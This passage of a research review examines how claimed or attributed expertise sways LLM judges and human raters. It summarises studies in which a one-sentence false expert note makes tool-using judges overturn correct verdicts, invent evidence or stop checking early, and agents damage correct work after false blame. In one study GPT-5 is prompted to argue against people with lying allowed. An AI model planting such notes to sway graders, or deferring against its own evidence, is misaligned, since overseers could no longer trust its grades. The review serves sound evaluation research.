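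Comparison with the anonymous submissions shows that judges gave a bonus for prestige, whereas the comparison of "expert" with "unknown" might reflect only a penalty for obscurity. However, the labels named real people and a real university, which the models' training data presumably covered extensively. The label "human expert in the field" gives no name, profession or rank. Experiments on medical and legal advice have varied the rank.

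### Expert roles on a panel of judges

Some systems have several models discuss an answer before they grade it, often with roles such as "expert" or "supervisor". Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, tested whether such a role gives one judge influence over another. They used ChatEval, a framework for discussions of this kind, with two judges who compared two responses over 12 turns. One was called "General Public". The other had one of nine titles, which the researchers grouped by a theory of social power from 1959:

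| Type of power | Source of the power | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Formal position | Judge, Foreman, Management |
| Referent | Respect or personal appeal | Supervisor, Leader, Mentor |
| Expert | Knowledge or skill | Specialist, Expert, Attorney |

The role instructions were identical except for the title. General Public spoke first, and both judges scored the responses during the discussion. Choi and colleagues recorded which response the titled judge preferred after its first remarks, then checked how often General Public preferred the same response before and after hearing those remarks. They counted a rise in agreement as a sign of authority bias.

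When DeepSeek R1 played both judges and one was labeled "Expert", the two agreed on 82.5% of 80 comparisons before the expert spoke and 92.5% two turns later. With GPT-4o, agreement rose from 70.0% to 76.3%. GPT-4o's titled judges often scored the two responses equally, and the judge labeled "General Public" almost never changed its scores to a tie to match. In discussions where the expert preferred one response, agreement rose from 85% to 100%.

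Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent roles have more influence than legitimate ones. Their figures support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1. With GPT-4o, agreement rose by an average of 7.9 points for the three expert titles and 1.6 for the three legitimate ones on the first dataset, and by 14.4 and 10.0 points on the second. With DeepSeek R1, it rose by 10.4 points for both types on the first dataset, and by 8.3 for the expert titles and 10.6 for the legitimate ones on the second. Agreement there started near 90%, which left little room for differences.

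A rise in agreement is also weak evidence of deference, because people and models tend to converge when they discuss something. In a second experiment, researchers took finished conversations between two judges called General Public and changed only the second judge's title. Without a title of authority, agreement between the two GPT-4o judges rose 7.5 points, from 91.3% to 98.8%. With the second judge renamed "Expert", it rose 5 points, from 65.0% to 70.0%. With DeepSeek R1, the expert title went with a larger rise, 13.8 points compared with 5 without it.

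The low initial agreement is perhaps the more interesting result. The new title made the second judge much less likely to share the first judge's opinion, though ties account for part of the drop. Choi and colleagues suggest that titled judges hold to their positions while the General Public judge is flexible, so the pair ends up closer to the expert's view without giving expertise any special weight.

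An assigned role differs from a claim of expertise in the graded text mainly because the role is an instruction from the system's designer to one of the judges. Like a persona prompt, it can change what that judge thinks of the two responses, and the other judge then reads that judge's arguments. An answer that begins "as a physician" instructs neither judge and can't add arguments to their discussion, so any effect has to come from how a judge interprets the claim. Choi and colleagues' results therefore matter mainly for the design of panels, where a judge called "Expert" may have more influence than its reasoning deserves.

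### Whose answers models follow

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave models an answer and its source without any supporting arguments. They asked four models 900 yes-or-no questions, split equally among reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. Before answering, the model read a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." In other versions, the answers came from friends or other language models. The reported answer was right half the time, whatever the source. This cue most closely resembles an expert endorsement, but the experts endorse an answer to a question rather than a text submitted for grading.

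The source of the advice made a large difference. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine respondents had given it. With only two possible answers, a model that would have been wrong anyway also counts as following the group, so the first column gives the range of error rates without any advice.

| Questions | No advice | Nine language models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
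| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16% | 37% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 16% | 39% |
| Moral judgment | 13–38% | 39% | 64% |

Attributing an answer to nine friends influenced the tested models about as much as attributing it to nine language models. So the tested models did more than copy whatever answer appeared in the prompt, and the word "experts" accounted for most of the extra errors.

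The models were not clearly wrong to follow the experts' advice. In real life, nine experts who agree on a reading question are usually right, and the models had no way to detect that the researchers had made the advice worthless. The case for calling the models' reliance on experts a bias is strongest in reading comprehension, where the prompt included the passage containing the answer.

Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probabilities that one model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned to "yes" and "no" before it answered. On the reading questions, nine experts with the wrong answer shifted the log-odds toward that answer by 8.0, compared with 3.7 for nine language models and 2.3 for nine friends. A shift of 8.0 multiplies the odds by nearly 3,000. Most answers still did not change, which shows how confident the model was to begin with. A count of changed verdicts can therefore miss a credential's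 strong effect on a judge's confidence, because the verdict may change only when the judge was close to undecided, as with the difficult code repairs in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

A judge often sees a competing answer alongside the one that claims expertise, and Bajaj and Tiganj's second experiment comes closer to that situation. The prompt reported one answer from a human and the opposite answer from a language model. When the human was a domain expert, the tested models changed their original answers on only 7% of the reading and reasoning questions and 13% of the moral ones. But when they did change, they sided with the expert in 81% to 95% of cases, compared with only 28% to 40% when the human was a friend.

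## Judges that can check the work themselves

The judges in the experiments so far could only read. A judge that grades a program without running it may reasonably treat a comment about the programmer as a clue to the program's quality. Many developers now give the judge tools to run tests, open files, query a database or search the web before it decides. A judge that can check the work this way will presumably rely less on an expert's opinion.

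Tools make judges more accurate. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 recorded attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks, such as reorganizing folders or researching a question on the web, and had judges decide which had succeeded. They scored the judges by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge passes failed attempts or fails successful ones. Judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read the record, but they still averaged only 0.72. That leaves many doubtful cases that an expert's opinion could decide.

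Brown and colleagues tested whether an expert's opinion sways a judge that has tools. They put a note in the judge's instructions giving an expert's verdict on the work, which served as an endorsement when it was favourable. None of the notes described who produced the work, so the results are only indirect evidence about claims such as "as a physician".

### One sentence against the judge's own checks

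The four judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each graded about 980 attempts by AI agents. Just over half came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports on real software. The rest came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from three parts of AJ-Bench: databases, file systems and web research. The judge received the full record of the agent's actions, along with tools for inspecting the result, and had to decide whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers took the correct verdict from each dataset's own checks.

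Each judge first graded the attempt three times without a note, and the majority result was its verdict. The researchers then added a one-sentence note that contradicted this verdict. If the judge had passed the attempt, the note said that a domain expert had already reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that it left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed the attempt, the note said that the expert had found that it met all of them. The note gave no reasons, and because it always opposed the judge, it was true only when the judge had been wrong. The judge then graded the attempt three more times with the note included.

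| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with false notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 47.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 50.5% |

The last column shows what would happen if an attacker knew which verdicts were correct and added notes only to those. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and became the least accurate with them.

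The table pools all attempts, so SWE-bench Verified dominates it. If each dataset counts equally, false notes overturned an average of 40% of Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, which seems to be the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%". The averages for the other judges are 38% for Qwen3-235B, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B and 17% for Sonnet 4.6. The rates vary far more across individual datasets. Qwen3-235B gave up 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on database tasks, while Sonnet 4.6 gave up only 10 of 393 on SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 4.6 had written the software repairs in that dataset, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own work.

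They also suggest that judges resist claimed expertise better when a test can settle the question, as with a software repair. Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B fit this pattern, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B lost 37% and 36% of their correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified.

Brown and colleagues did not measure how many verdicts would have changed by chance after three more plain runs. They also tried a much weaker note, in which an unnamed person admits they "only skimmed" the work and thinks the agent might not have finished. It overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note. They take the 11% as a sign that even an offhand remark can bias a judge, but part of it may be chance. The 20-point difference between the two notes is harder to attribute to chance.

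All four judges gave way more often when they had been wrong than when they had been right. Their own checks therefore seem to have offered some protection, or else their wrong verdicts were simply less stable. Either way, following an expert isn't always a mistake. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability $p$, regardless of what the judge thinks, and a note that agrees with the judge changes nothing. Opposing notes corrected 150 of Opus 4.7's wrong verdicts and overturned 287 correct ones, so the reviewer's notes improve its accuracy on balance if

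$$150\,p > 287\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if } p > 0.66.$$

For Sonnet 4.6 the threshold is about 0.49. A real expert who had studied the work might well exceed both thresholds, but a judge may give the same weight to an unverified claim of expertise.

### What gave the note its force

To find out which parts of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues used a finer measure and only one judge, Sonnet 4.6. It read failed attempts from three of the datasets and marked which of seven or nine types of error each one contained. The note attributed every type on the list to the attempt. They measured its effect as the share of the remaining types that the judge added:

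$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{types marked with the note} - \text{types marked without it}}{\text{types on the list} - \text{types marked without it}}$$

If the judge marks two of seven types without a note and five with it, the effect is 3/5, or 60%.

| What varied | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Form | States that the errors are present | 46–65% |
| | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
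| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier model judge | 38% |
| Firmness | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Position | In the judge's instructions | 77% |
| | In a message after the record | 66% |
| | Inside the record under review | 43% |

An assertion that the errors were present moved the judge two to three times as much as a request to look for them. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a neutral sentence of the same length, while an assertion with no source reached 62%. So most of the effect came from the assertion, and the expert's name added to it.

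How much the claim of expertise added is uncertain. The expert's note differed from the reviewer's only in the words "by a domain expert", and it scored 11 points higher. But two notes that both attributed the errors to an expert, in slightly different words, scored 65% and 80%, so phrasing alone can evidently shift the result by more than 11 points. The 42-point gap between an expert and an earlier model judge is a safer finding, and it agrees with Bajaj and Tiganj, who found that models followed experts' wrong answers far more often than those of other language models.

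A confident assertion can also mislead newer models that are doing a task rather than judging one. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a user's wrong suggestion to standard tasks, often phrased as "I think the issue is in...". The user claimed no expertise, and in most of the tests the models had tools to check the suggestion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 67.9% to 61.7%. An agent has more reason to go along with its user than a judge has to accept a stranger's verdict, so these drops can't be used to estimate the effect on judges.

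The note's position matters most for expertise claims, because they always appear in the graded text. When Brown and colleagues moved the same note from the judge's instructions into the record, as if it were one of the agent's own messages, its effect fell from 77% to 43%. Repeating the note in 5 or 25 places did not increase the effect. Sonnet 4.6 apparently gave more weight to its instructions than to the material under review, as a good judge should, but it still gave the material too much weight.

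The ablations are limited in a way the pass-or-fail test isn't, because nobody knew for certain which errors each attempt contained. Some of the error types the judge added may therefore have been present. The notes also contained only claims that the work had errors.

In the pass-or-fail test, notes reporting failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes reporting success. Across the four judges, the figures were 53% and 14% for web research, 61% and 34% for databases, 50% and 18% for file systems, and 28% and 5% for Terminal-Bench. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where notes reporting failure overturned 21% and notes reporting success overturned 36%. An expertise claim is meant to help the answer that contains it, so the figures for notes reporting success are the better guide to its possible effect.

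### How judges end up agreeing with the note

A judge with tools could go wrong by not using them. Brown and colleagues compared each judge's work with and without the note and found that this was rarely the main problem for the Claude models. They sorted the harmful changes into three types:

- Over-trust: the judge investigates about as well as before and reaches the same conclusion, then changes its verdict to match the note.
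- Fabrication: the judge invents evidence, or a requirement that the task never contained.
- Stopping early: the judge finds something that fits the note and skips the check that would have refuted it.

In one database task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to an existing table. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their identification numbers and required fields, and compared some of them with the task data. Everything matched, and it passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. In the other run, the judge read in a note that a domain expert had verified that the agent "DEFINITELY did NOT succeed", a firmer wording than in the main experiment. It ran much the same checks and wrote that the database evidence was clear. It then recounted the rows and found nothing wrong, but failed the work with a confidence of 0.70. It listed the expert's verdict as evidence, alongside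 the rows that contradicted it, and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence".

Anyone who read that explanation would notice the problem, but over-trust can be harder to spot when the task leaves room for interpretation. In a web research task about films, the agent had named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving its address. The judge accepted the footnote when it had no note, reasoning that the footnote implied the address. When given a note reporting failure, it found the same footnote but counted the missing address against the agent. It also objected to a link to the Simple English edition of Wikipedia, which it had accepted before. These objections sound like those of a strict grader, so a reader who hadn't seen the first run would have little cause to suspect that the note had influenced the judge.

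Over-trust made up 75% of the harmful changes for Opus 4.7 and 67% for Sonnet 4.6. The two open judges more often invented evidence or stopped early. Three language models classified the changes by majority vote, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. When three people classified 97 of the cases by hand, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% (9 cases) to fabrication. The models had labelled 26 of the same cases as fabrication. Over-trust was the most common type in both classifications, but the models probably overcounted fabrication.

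Judges do sometimes fabricate, though. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had sorted all its files correctly, then failed the work because it assumed a hidden checker would look in a different folder. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* describes a medical parallel.

In one example from this 2026 paper, a language model received an expert's wrong hint about a diagnosis. It then redefined a clinical finding that points to one particular disease so that the expert's answer would fit. The paper's models are small, with eight or nine billion parameters.

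In an example from Brown and colleagues, a favourable note led the judge to stop checking early. An agent was supposed to analyse a company's salary records but made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that. Without a note, the judge looked at the real tables, found 240,124 current salaries, and rated the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When a note said that an expert had found the work complete, the judge stopped at the invented table and gave the work 95. It noticed that the agent had created its own data but called this a minor concern.

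### Why a judge would override its own evidence

The Claude judges' correct verdicts changed slightly more often in runs where they took more investigative steps, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23, while the open judges showed the opposite pattern. Brown and colleagues conclude that the note most affects the judges that investigate hardest. But the study did not assign the number of steps, and difficult cases could produce the same weak correlation because they take longer and leave more doubt.

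A judge may over-trust an expert's verdict because it treats the verdict as a sign that its own checks missed something. A real expert might know of a requirement that the judge overlooked. Alternatively, the judge may take a sentence in its instructions as a hint about the verdict the designer wants. The weaker effect of a note inside the record fits the second explanation, though a judge might also treat such a note as less reliable.

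Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, changed a source's standing while keeping its content the same. The judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They had no tools, but they saw the relevant evidence: the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, and in some runs a line from an official record. For 24 of the answers, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

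Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors without the record but only one with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. When the same line appeared as an unverified note from an automated tagger, the first three judges again caught most of the errors, although the recovery was not statistically significant for Claude. They also objected to more standards that were still in force, a mistake that trusting the record had reduced. The cue was an official record rather than an expert, but the experiment suggests that judges can defer to a source's status even when they can see the evidence.

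Agents behave similarly when a person wrongly blames them for a fault. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, had 14 models do or take over correct work, then accused them of causing a problem. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 20% of runs, and in 59% of those it had first cited the evidence for leaving the work alone. The much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B did damage in 60% of runs, nearly always after accepting the blame. The difference between these two models resembles the split between Claude and the open models in Brown and colleagues' test. Accusations from someone in authority led to more damage than those that stressed urgency, offered supposed evidence or were worded neutrally. However, Mao and colleagues' agents had no way to settle the accusation by checking, so their deference was easier to excuse than that of a judge who had just counted the rows.

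If over-trust is the main cause, better tools alone won't solve the problem. Brown and colleagues found that short written precautions reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

### From a reviewer's verdict to "as a physician"

The sentence "I am answering this as a practising physician" names a source but gives no verdict on the answer. It may have little effect on the judge by itself, like the notes that named a source and asserted nothing. "As a physician, I can confirm that ibuprofen is definitely safe with warfarin" combines the credential with a firm conclusion and may have more effect. This is an inference, because Brown and colleagues tested a reviewer's verdict, not an author's description of himself.

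Several differences suggest that claimed expertise would have a smaller effect than their note did. The claim appears in the graded text, where their note lost nearly half its effect. It favours the work, and favourable notes overturned fewer correct verdicts on four of the five datasets. It also comes from the party that benefits from a good grade. But a judge can't run a test suite on medical advice. It can look up a drug interaction, but it must then decide how the warning applies to the patient, which leaves more room for over-trust.

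The results from graded code also cast doubt on the combination, because most judges hardly reacted to comments that joined a credential to a promise that the program worked. To test whether the credential adds anything to the assurance, an experimenter would need to have a judge with tools grade four versions of the warfarin answer: one plain, one with the credential, one with the firm assurance and one with both.

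## How human raters respond to the same claims

Reading "I am answering this as a practising physician" above the wrong warfarin answer may affect someone in three ways. She may come to believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. She may think more highly of the author. And if her job is to grade the answer, she may give it 8 out of 10 instead of 6. Psychologists have mostly studied the first two effects, belief in the message and the perceived credibility of its source. Model judges give grades, so their results should be compared with the third effect, which doesn't follow from the other two because a reader can trust a physician and still think he argued his case badly.

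### One experiment with all three outcomes

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured something close to all three. They gave history students at Yale four short articles on controversies of the time, such as whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription and whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its author or publication. For some students, the antihistamine article was credited to the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine", and for others to a mass-circulation picture magazine. The submarine article was credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. The text was the same under either name, so these were author labels.

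Five days earlier, the students had rated the trustworthiness of a long list of sources in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. About 95% called the medical journal trustworthy, and 6% said the same of the magazine. For Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, the figures were 94% and 1%. Reading the articles did not significantly change these ratings.

Hovland and Weiss measured belief as the share of cases in which a student moved toward the article's position minus the share in which a student moved away from it. The difference was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

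Students also judged whether the facts in the article justified the author's conclusion. This was the experiment's closest equivalent to grading, because a student could answer from the text alone. Students found the conclusion justified in 58% of cases when the article had a trusted name on it and in 42% when it had a distrusted one. They thought the presentation was fair in 66% and 55% of cases, respectively. They did about equally well on a quiz about the contents, with 84% and 82% correct answers. So they seem to have absorbed the distrusted articles just as well but judged the same reasoning to be weaker.

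The students' own opinions mattered about as much as the names. Students who already agreed with an article's position found its conclusion justified in 62% of cases, compared with 43% for everyone else. Similarly, a rater who has taken ibuprofen with warfarin for years may give a good grade to an answer that wrongly calls the combination safe, whoever wrote it.

The main analysis covers only 61 students, and the effect differed a lot between topics. Attributing an article to Oppenheimer produced a net opinion change of 36%, while attributing it to *Pravda* produced none. But on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist changed slightly more minds than *Fortune* magazine. Hovland and Weiss did not test articles without a named source. They suspected that the difference came mainly from students rejecting the distrusted sources, and they called for a neutral baseline. The experiments that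 compared "expert" with "unknown" labels on model judges also lack this baseline. *Pravda* had a motive to mislead, which is different from lacking expertise, so the sources differed in honesty at least as much as in expertise.

### Knowledge, prior opinions and time

Later experiments make it possible to ask which readers rely on the source most. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 53 data sets with about 4,500 participants, including Hovland and Weiss's. In each one, researchers attributed a persuasive message to a credible source for some readers and to a non-credible source for others. The effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of agreement:

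$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{credible}} - \bar{x}_{\text{non-credible}}}{s}$$

Right after reading, $d$ was 0.35 on average. If agreement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random reader of the credible version agrees more than a random reader of the other version with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 60% for $d = 0.35$, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

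The average covers very different situations. Kumkale and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether readers probably already had an opinion on the topic and by how much they probably knew about it. On average, the later measurement came about two weeks after the first.

| Readers | $d$ right after reading | $d$ later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
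| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

In the first row, a random reader of the credible version agrees more than a random reader of the other version 70% of the time, and in the last row 57% of the time. A layperson who grades the warfarin answer without knowing what warfarin does belongs in the first row. Many people who rate technical answers from language models are presumably in that position for at least some questions.

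These are differences between experiments, though, which also differ in other ways. Two coders estimated readers' knowledge from the topic and the original researchers' remarks, not by testing the readers. Kumkale and colleagues also left out experiments in which readers did not see one source as more credible than the other. That suits their purpose, but it means the figures apply to credentials that readers notice and believe. A rater who skims past "as a physician", or who doubts it, should react less.

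The usual explanation for the pattern is that people fall back on simple rules when they can't or don't want to work through the arguments. The standard example is "experts can be trusted." Chaiken (1980) was among the first to base a theory of persuasion on such rules. The theory predicts that people rely less on the source when they know enough to judge the content. The table supports this for readers with no prior opinion, but knowledge made no significant difference for readers who already had one.

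The theory also predicts that readers rely less on the source when the outcome matters to them personally, but the data don't support this. Among readers with prior opinions, $d$ was 0.33 for topics that affected them directly and 0.31 for topics that didn't. Among readers without prior opinions, it was 0.73 and 0.62, but the 0.73 comes from only two experiments. If the same holds for grading, telling raters that their scores are important won't do much to reduce the influence of credentials, and raters would need a way to check the answer.

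A 1966 set of experiments in Kumkale and colleagues' data suggests that evidence in a message can sometimes substitute for a credible source. When a message on federal control of education contained no evidence, a credible source made it more persuasive ($d$ = 0.35). When the message included evidence, the effect was −0.18, not distinguishable from zero. But for a message on capital punishment, the source had about the same effect with evidence (0.30) as without it (0.32). An author's title may therefore still influence a grader when the answer is well supported.

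The effect of the source weakens over time. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, it vanished within four weeks. Net opinion change fell from 23.0% to 12.3% for trusted sources and rose from 6.6% to 14.0% for distrusted ones, as if the students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with *Pravda*. More than half could still name the source when asked, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the change. In the meta-analysis, the effect shrank from 0.35 to 0.21 but didn't disappear. This is a problem for grading because a rater scores an answer as soon as she has read it, when the source has the most influence. Asking her to grade it again two weeks later, without the label, might give a better score, but few evaluators will wait that long.

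*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and found that highly credible sources generally persuaded people more than less credible ones, but persuaded them less under certain conditions. It would therefore not be very surprising if a rater gave a self-declared physician a lower score.

### Expert reviewers and a famous name

If knowledge protects readers from being swayed by an author's reputation, expert raters should hardly react to it. Peer review is a good test because reviewers are specialists whose task is to judge the quality of a text.

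In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had more than 54,000 citations, while Inoua, his former doctoral student, had 42. The team invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a real journal, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, a news report on the experiment. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither, so no reviewer saw a false name.

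Of the reviewers who saw no name, 48% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw Smith's name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. More researchers also agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name, a separate effect from their verdict on the text.

Comparison with reviewers who saw no name shows that fame and obscurity both affected the rejection rate. Smith's name lowered it by 25 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by 17.

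These expert readers reacted strongly, which seems to contradict the meta-analysis, possibly because the paper was a borderline case. Reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject it, so a name could easily sway the decision either way. Zhao and colleagues' model judge was likewise easiest to mislead on the hardest code repairs. Also, "high knowledge" in the meta-analysis means ordinary familiarity with a topic such as capital punishment, on which readers already have opinions. A specialist reading a new paper is trained to assess it but has no settled opinion and can't check everything in it.

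A pharmacist grading the warfarin answer is in a much better position than Huber and colleagues' reviewers because she knows the answer is wrong, so the author's title should make little difference to her. Where specialists disagree, such as on when to stop a drug before an operation, she may be as easily influenced as a reviewer with a borderline paper. This is a guess, because neither the meta-analysis nor the peer-review experiment gave laypeople and professionals the same text with the same label.

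Huber and colleagues tested one paper and one pair of authors. The two names differ in more than fame, since a reviewer might guess nationality or ethnicity from them. The label also gave a name, such as "Vernon Smith", whose reputation a reviewer can check, rather than a statement of expertise like "as an economist", which anyone can type.

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, a top economist's name raised GPT's ratings of papers, just as Smith's name raised human reviewers' ratings. But an unknown man's name also raised GPT's ratings slightly, whereas human reviewers supported the finance paper much less when it carried Inoua's name. Perhaps people penalize obscurity and GPT doesn't. However, the random name contained less information for the model than a reviewer could find by looking up Inoua. The models also had to predict how a paper would do at leading journals. If human reviewers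 favor famous authors this much, it is reasonable for a model to predict that a famous author's paper will succeed.

### "As a doctor" in a conversation

In the human experiments so far, someone other than the author supplied the label. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an expertise claim. In its experiment, GPT-5 argued with people in the United States about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 at the start, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. GPT-5 always argued against the participant's first answer, and its prompt allowed it to lie.

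Another model then scored every message from 0 to 2 on each of Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: logos (reasoning), pathos (emotion) and ethos (the speaker's own credibility). The scoring instructions give "As a doctor..." and "I've worked in this field for 20 years..." as examples of ethos. They exclude references to other people's expertise unless the speaker uses them to look more credible, so in principle the ethos score separates expertise claims from expert endorsements.

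Moore and colleagues related the average scores in each conversation to how far the participant moved toward GPT-5's side, controlling for starting opinion. In the main set of 32 conversations, an increase of one standard deviation in ethos was associated with roughly 10 points less movement on the 100-point scale ($p = 0.048$). Reasoning and emotion showed no clear relationship with persuasion. The researchers also found a negative coefficient for ethos ($-0.161$, $p = 0.031$) when they applied a similar analysis to 750 debates from an older study of GPT-4's persuasiveness.

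The evidence is too weak to conclude that saying "as a doctor" puts people off. The first result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and it comes from a test of three kinds of appeal in 32 conversations. In a further set of 84 conversations, ethos did not significantly distinguish the participants who changed their minds a lot from those who barely changed them. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

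The credibility claims were not assigned at random, either. GPT-5 may have mentioned its supposed experience mainly when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance led to the claims. Its prompt also limited each message to 300 characters, so a sentence about credentials left less room for anything else. An experiment that added "as a doctor" to half of the messages and changed nothing else would show the effect of the claims themselves, but Moore and colleagues did not run one.

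It's also unclear how many of the high scores came from professional credentials. Ethos includes assurances of honesty, such as "I have no stake in this". The short example of ethos in the paper's main text includes "an ER doctor told me", which is closer to an endorsement than a claim about the speaker.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether participants knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions on their screens described the other party as "another participant", and according to the ethics statement, they were told about the AI after the experiment. But according to the description of recruitment, they were told to expect an AI system. The conflict matters because a person who knows that a language model is writing can see that "as a doctor" is false, and her distrust would then be a reaction to a lie.

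The choice of topics also limits the result. Moore and colleagues chose subjective statements because they expected that people with weak opinions on a factual question might simply go by the speaker's credibility. Kumkale and colleagues did find that people without a prior opinion relied most on the source. So even if self-promotion fails in an argument about social media, where most people have a view, it could still work on a patient who has never heard of the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen. The participants also reported their own beliefs and didn't grade GPT-5's messages, so nobody knows whether including a credential would have raised or lowered a message's score.

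Credibility that a speaker has earned may differ from credibility that he only claims. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier study of online debates, which found that a participant's reputation itself affected who won. That kind of reputation comes from other users and is hard to fake.

### People and models side by side

The best way to compare people with model judges is to give both the same answers with the same cue. Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in the experiment from which CALM took its method. However, their authority cue was a fake reference and the models they tested are long out of date, so their results don't show whether people or current judges respond more strongly to a claim like "as a physician". *The human-authorship halo* also tested both groups, with newer models, but it compared human authors with AI authors in a literary task where nobody claimed professional expertise.

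Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested a credential on 13 open models, though not on people. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, product or event that disagreed on one fact, and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then named a source for each table and measured the preference for the first source as

$$\text{preference} = P(\text{first version} \mid \text{sources named}) - P(\text{first version} \mid \text{no sources})$$

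averaged over thousands of pairs in both orders. Most models gave more weight to governments and newspapers than to private persons. An academic title before a person's name helped as well, but only slightly. Schuster and colleagues contrast this with human studies in which titles made a source more credible. Those studies also found that people give men more credibility, while most of the models leaned slightly toward women.

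The seemingly larger effect of titles on people than on models comes from results that measure different outcomes, since the human studies measured the credibility of the source, while the models chose which fact to accept. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models stated stronger preferences than their choices had shown in 139 of 195 comparisons, and significant preferences in the opposite direction in 38. These comparisons cover every type of source in the study, not only titles. A developer who asks a model whether it trusts physicians more than laypeople will therefore learn little about how it grades answers from each group.

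Language models used in place of human raters may not respond as people would. Moore and colleagues had models simulate participants, then tried to persuade them either with arguments from GPT-5 or by just repeating that a statement was true or false. Repetition moved the simulated participants about 8 to 10 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did. Repetition wasn't tested on real participants, so there is no human result for comparison. But people would have to be remarkably easy to convince for these simulations to be accurate, and a test of credentials on simulated raters could be just as inaccurate.

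Research on citing sources has the same problem of mixed outcomes. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998), a meta-analysis of experiments in which a message did or did not cite its sources, treated persuasion and credibility as separate results and did not measure quality. CALM's fake citations are a similar subject, but CALM counted changed verdicts, which correspond to neither persuasion nor credibility.

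The table shows the human results beside those for model judges. The units differ, so figures in the same row can't be compared by size. A dash means that none of these experiments gives a figure for that combination, though other studies may.

| Cue | People: belief | People: credibility of the source | People: verdict on the text | Model judges: verdict or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise claim in the first person | More claims to credibility, including honesty, went with less persuasion (Moore and colleagues) | — | — | — |
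| Comment crediting an expert | — | — | — | Between 1.6 points fewer and 1.7 points more programs accepted, six main judges (Moon and colleagues) |
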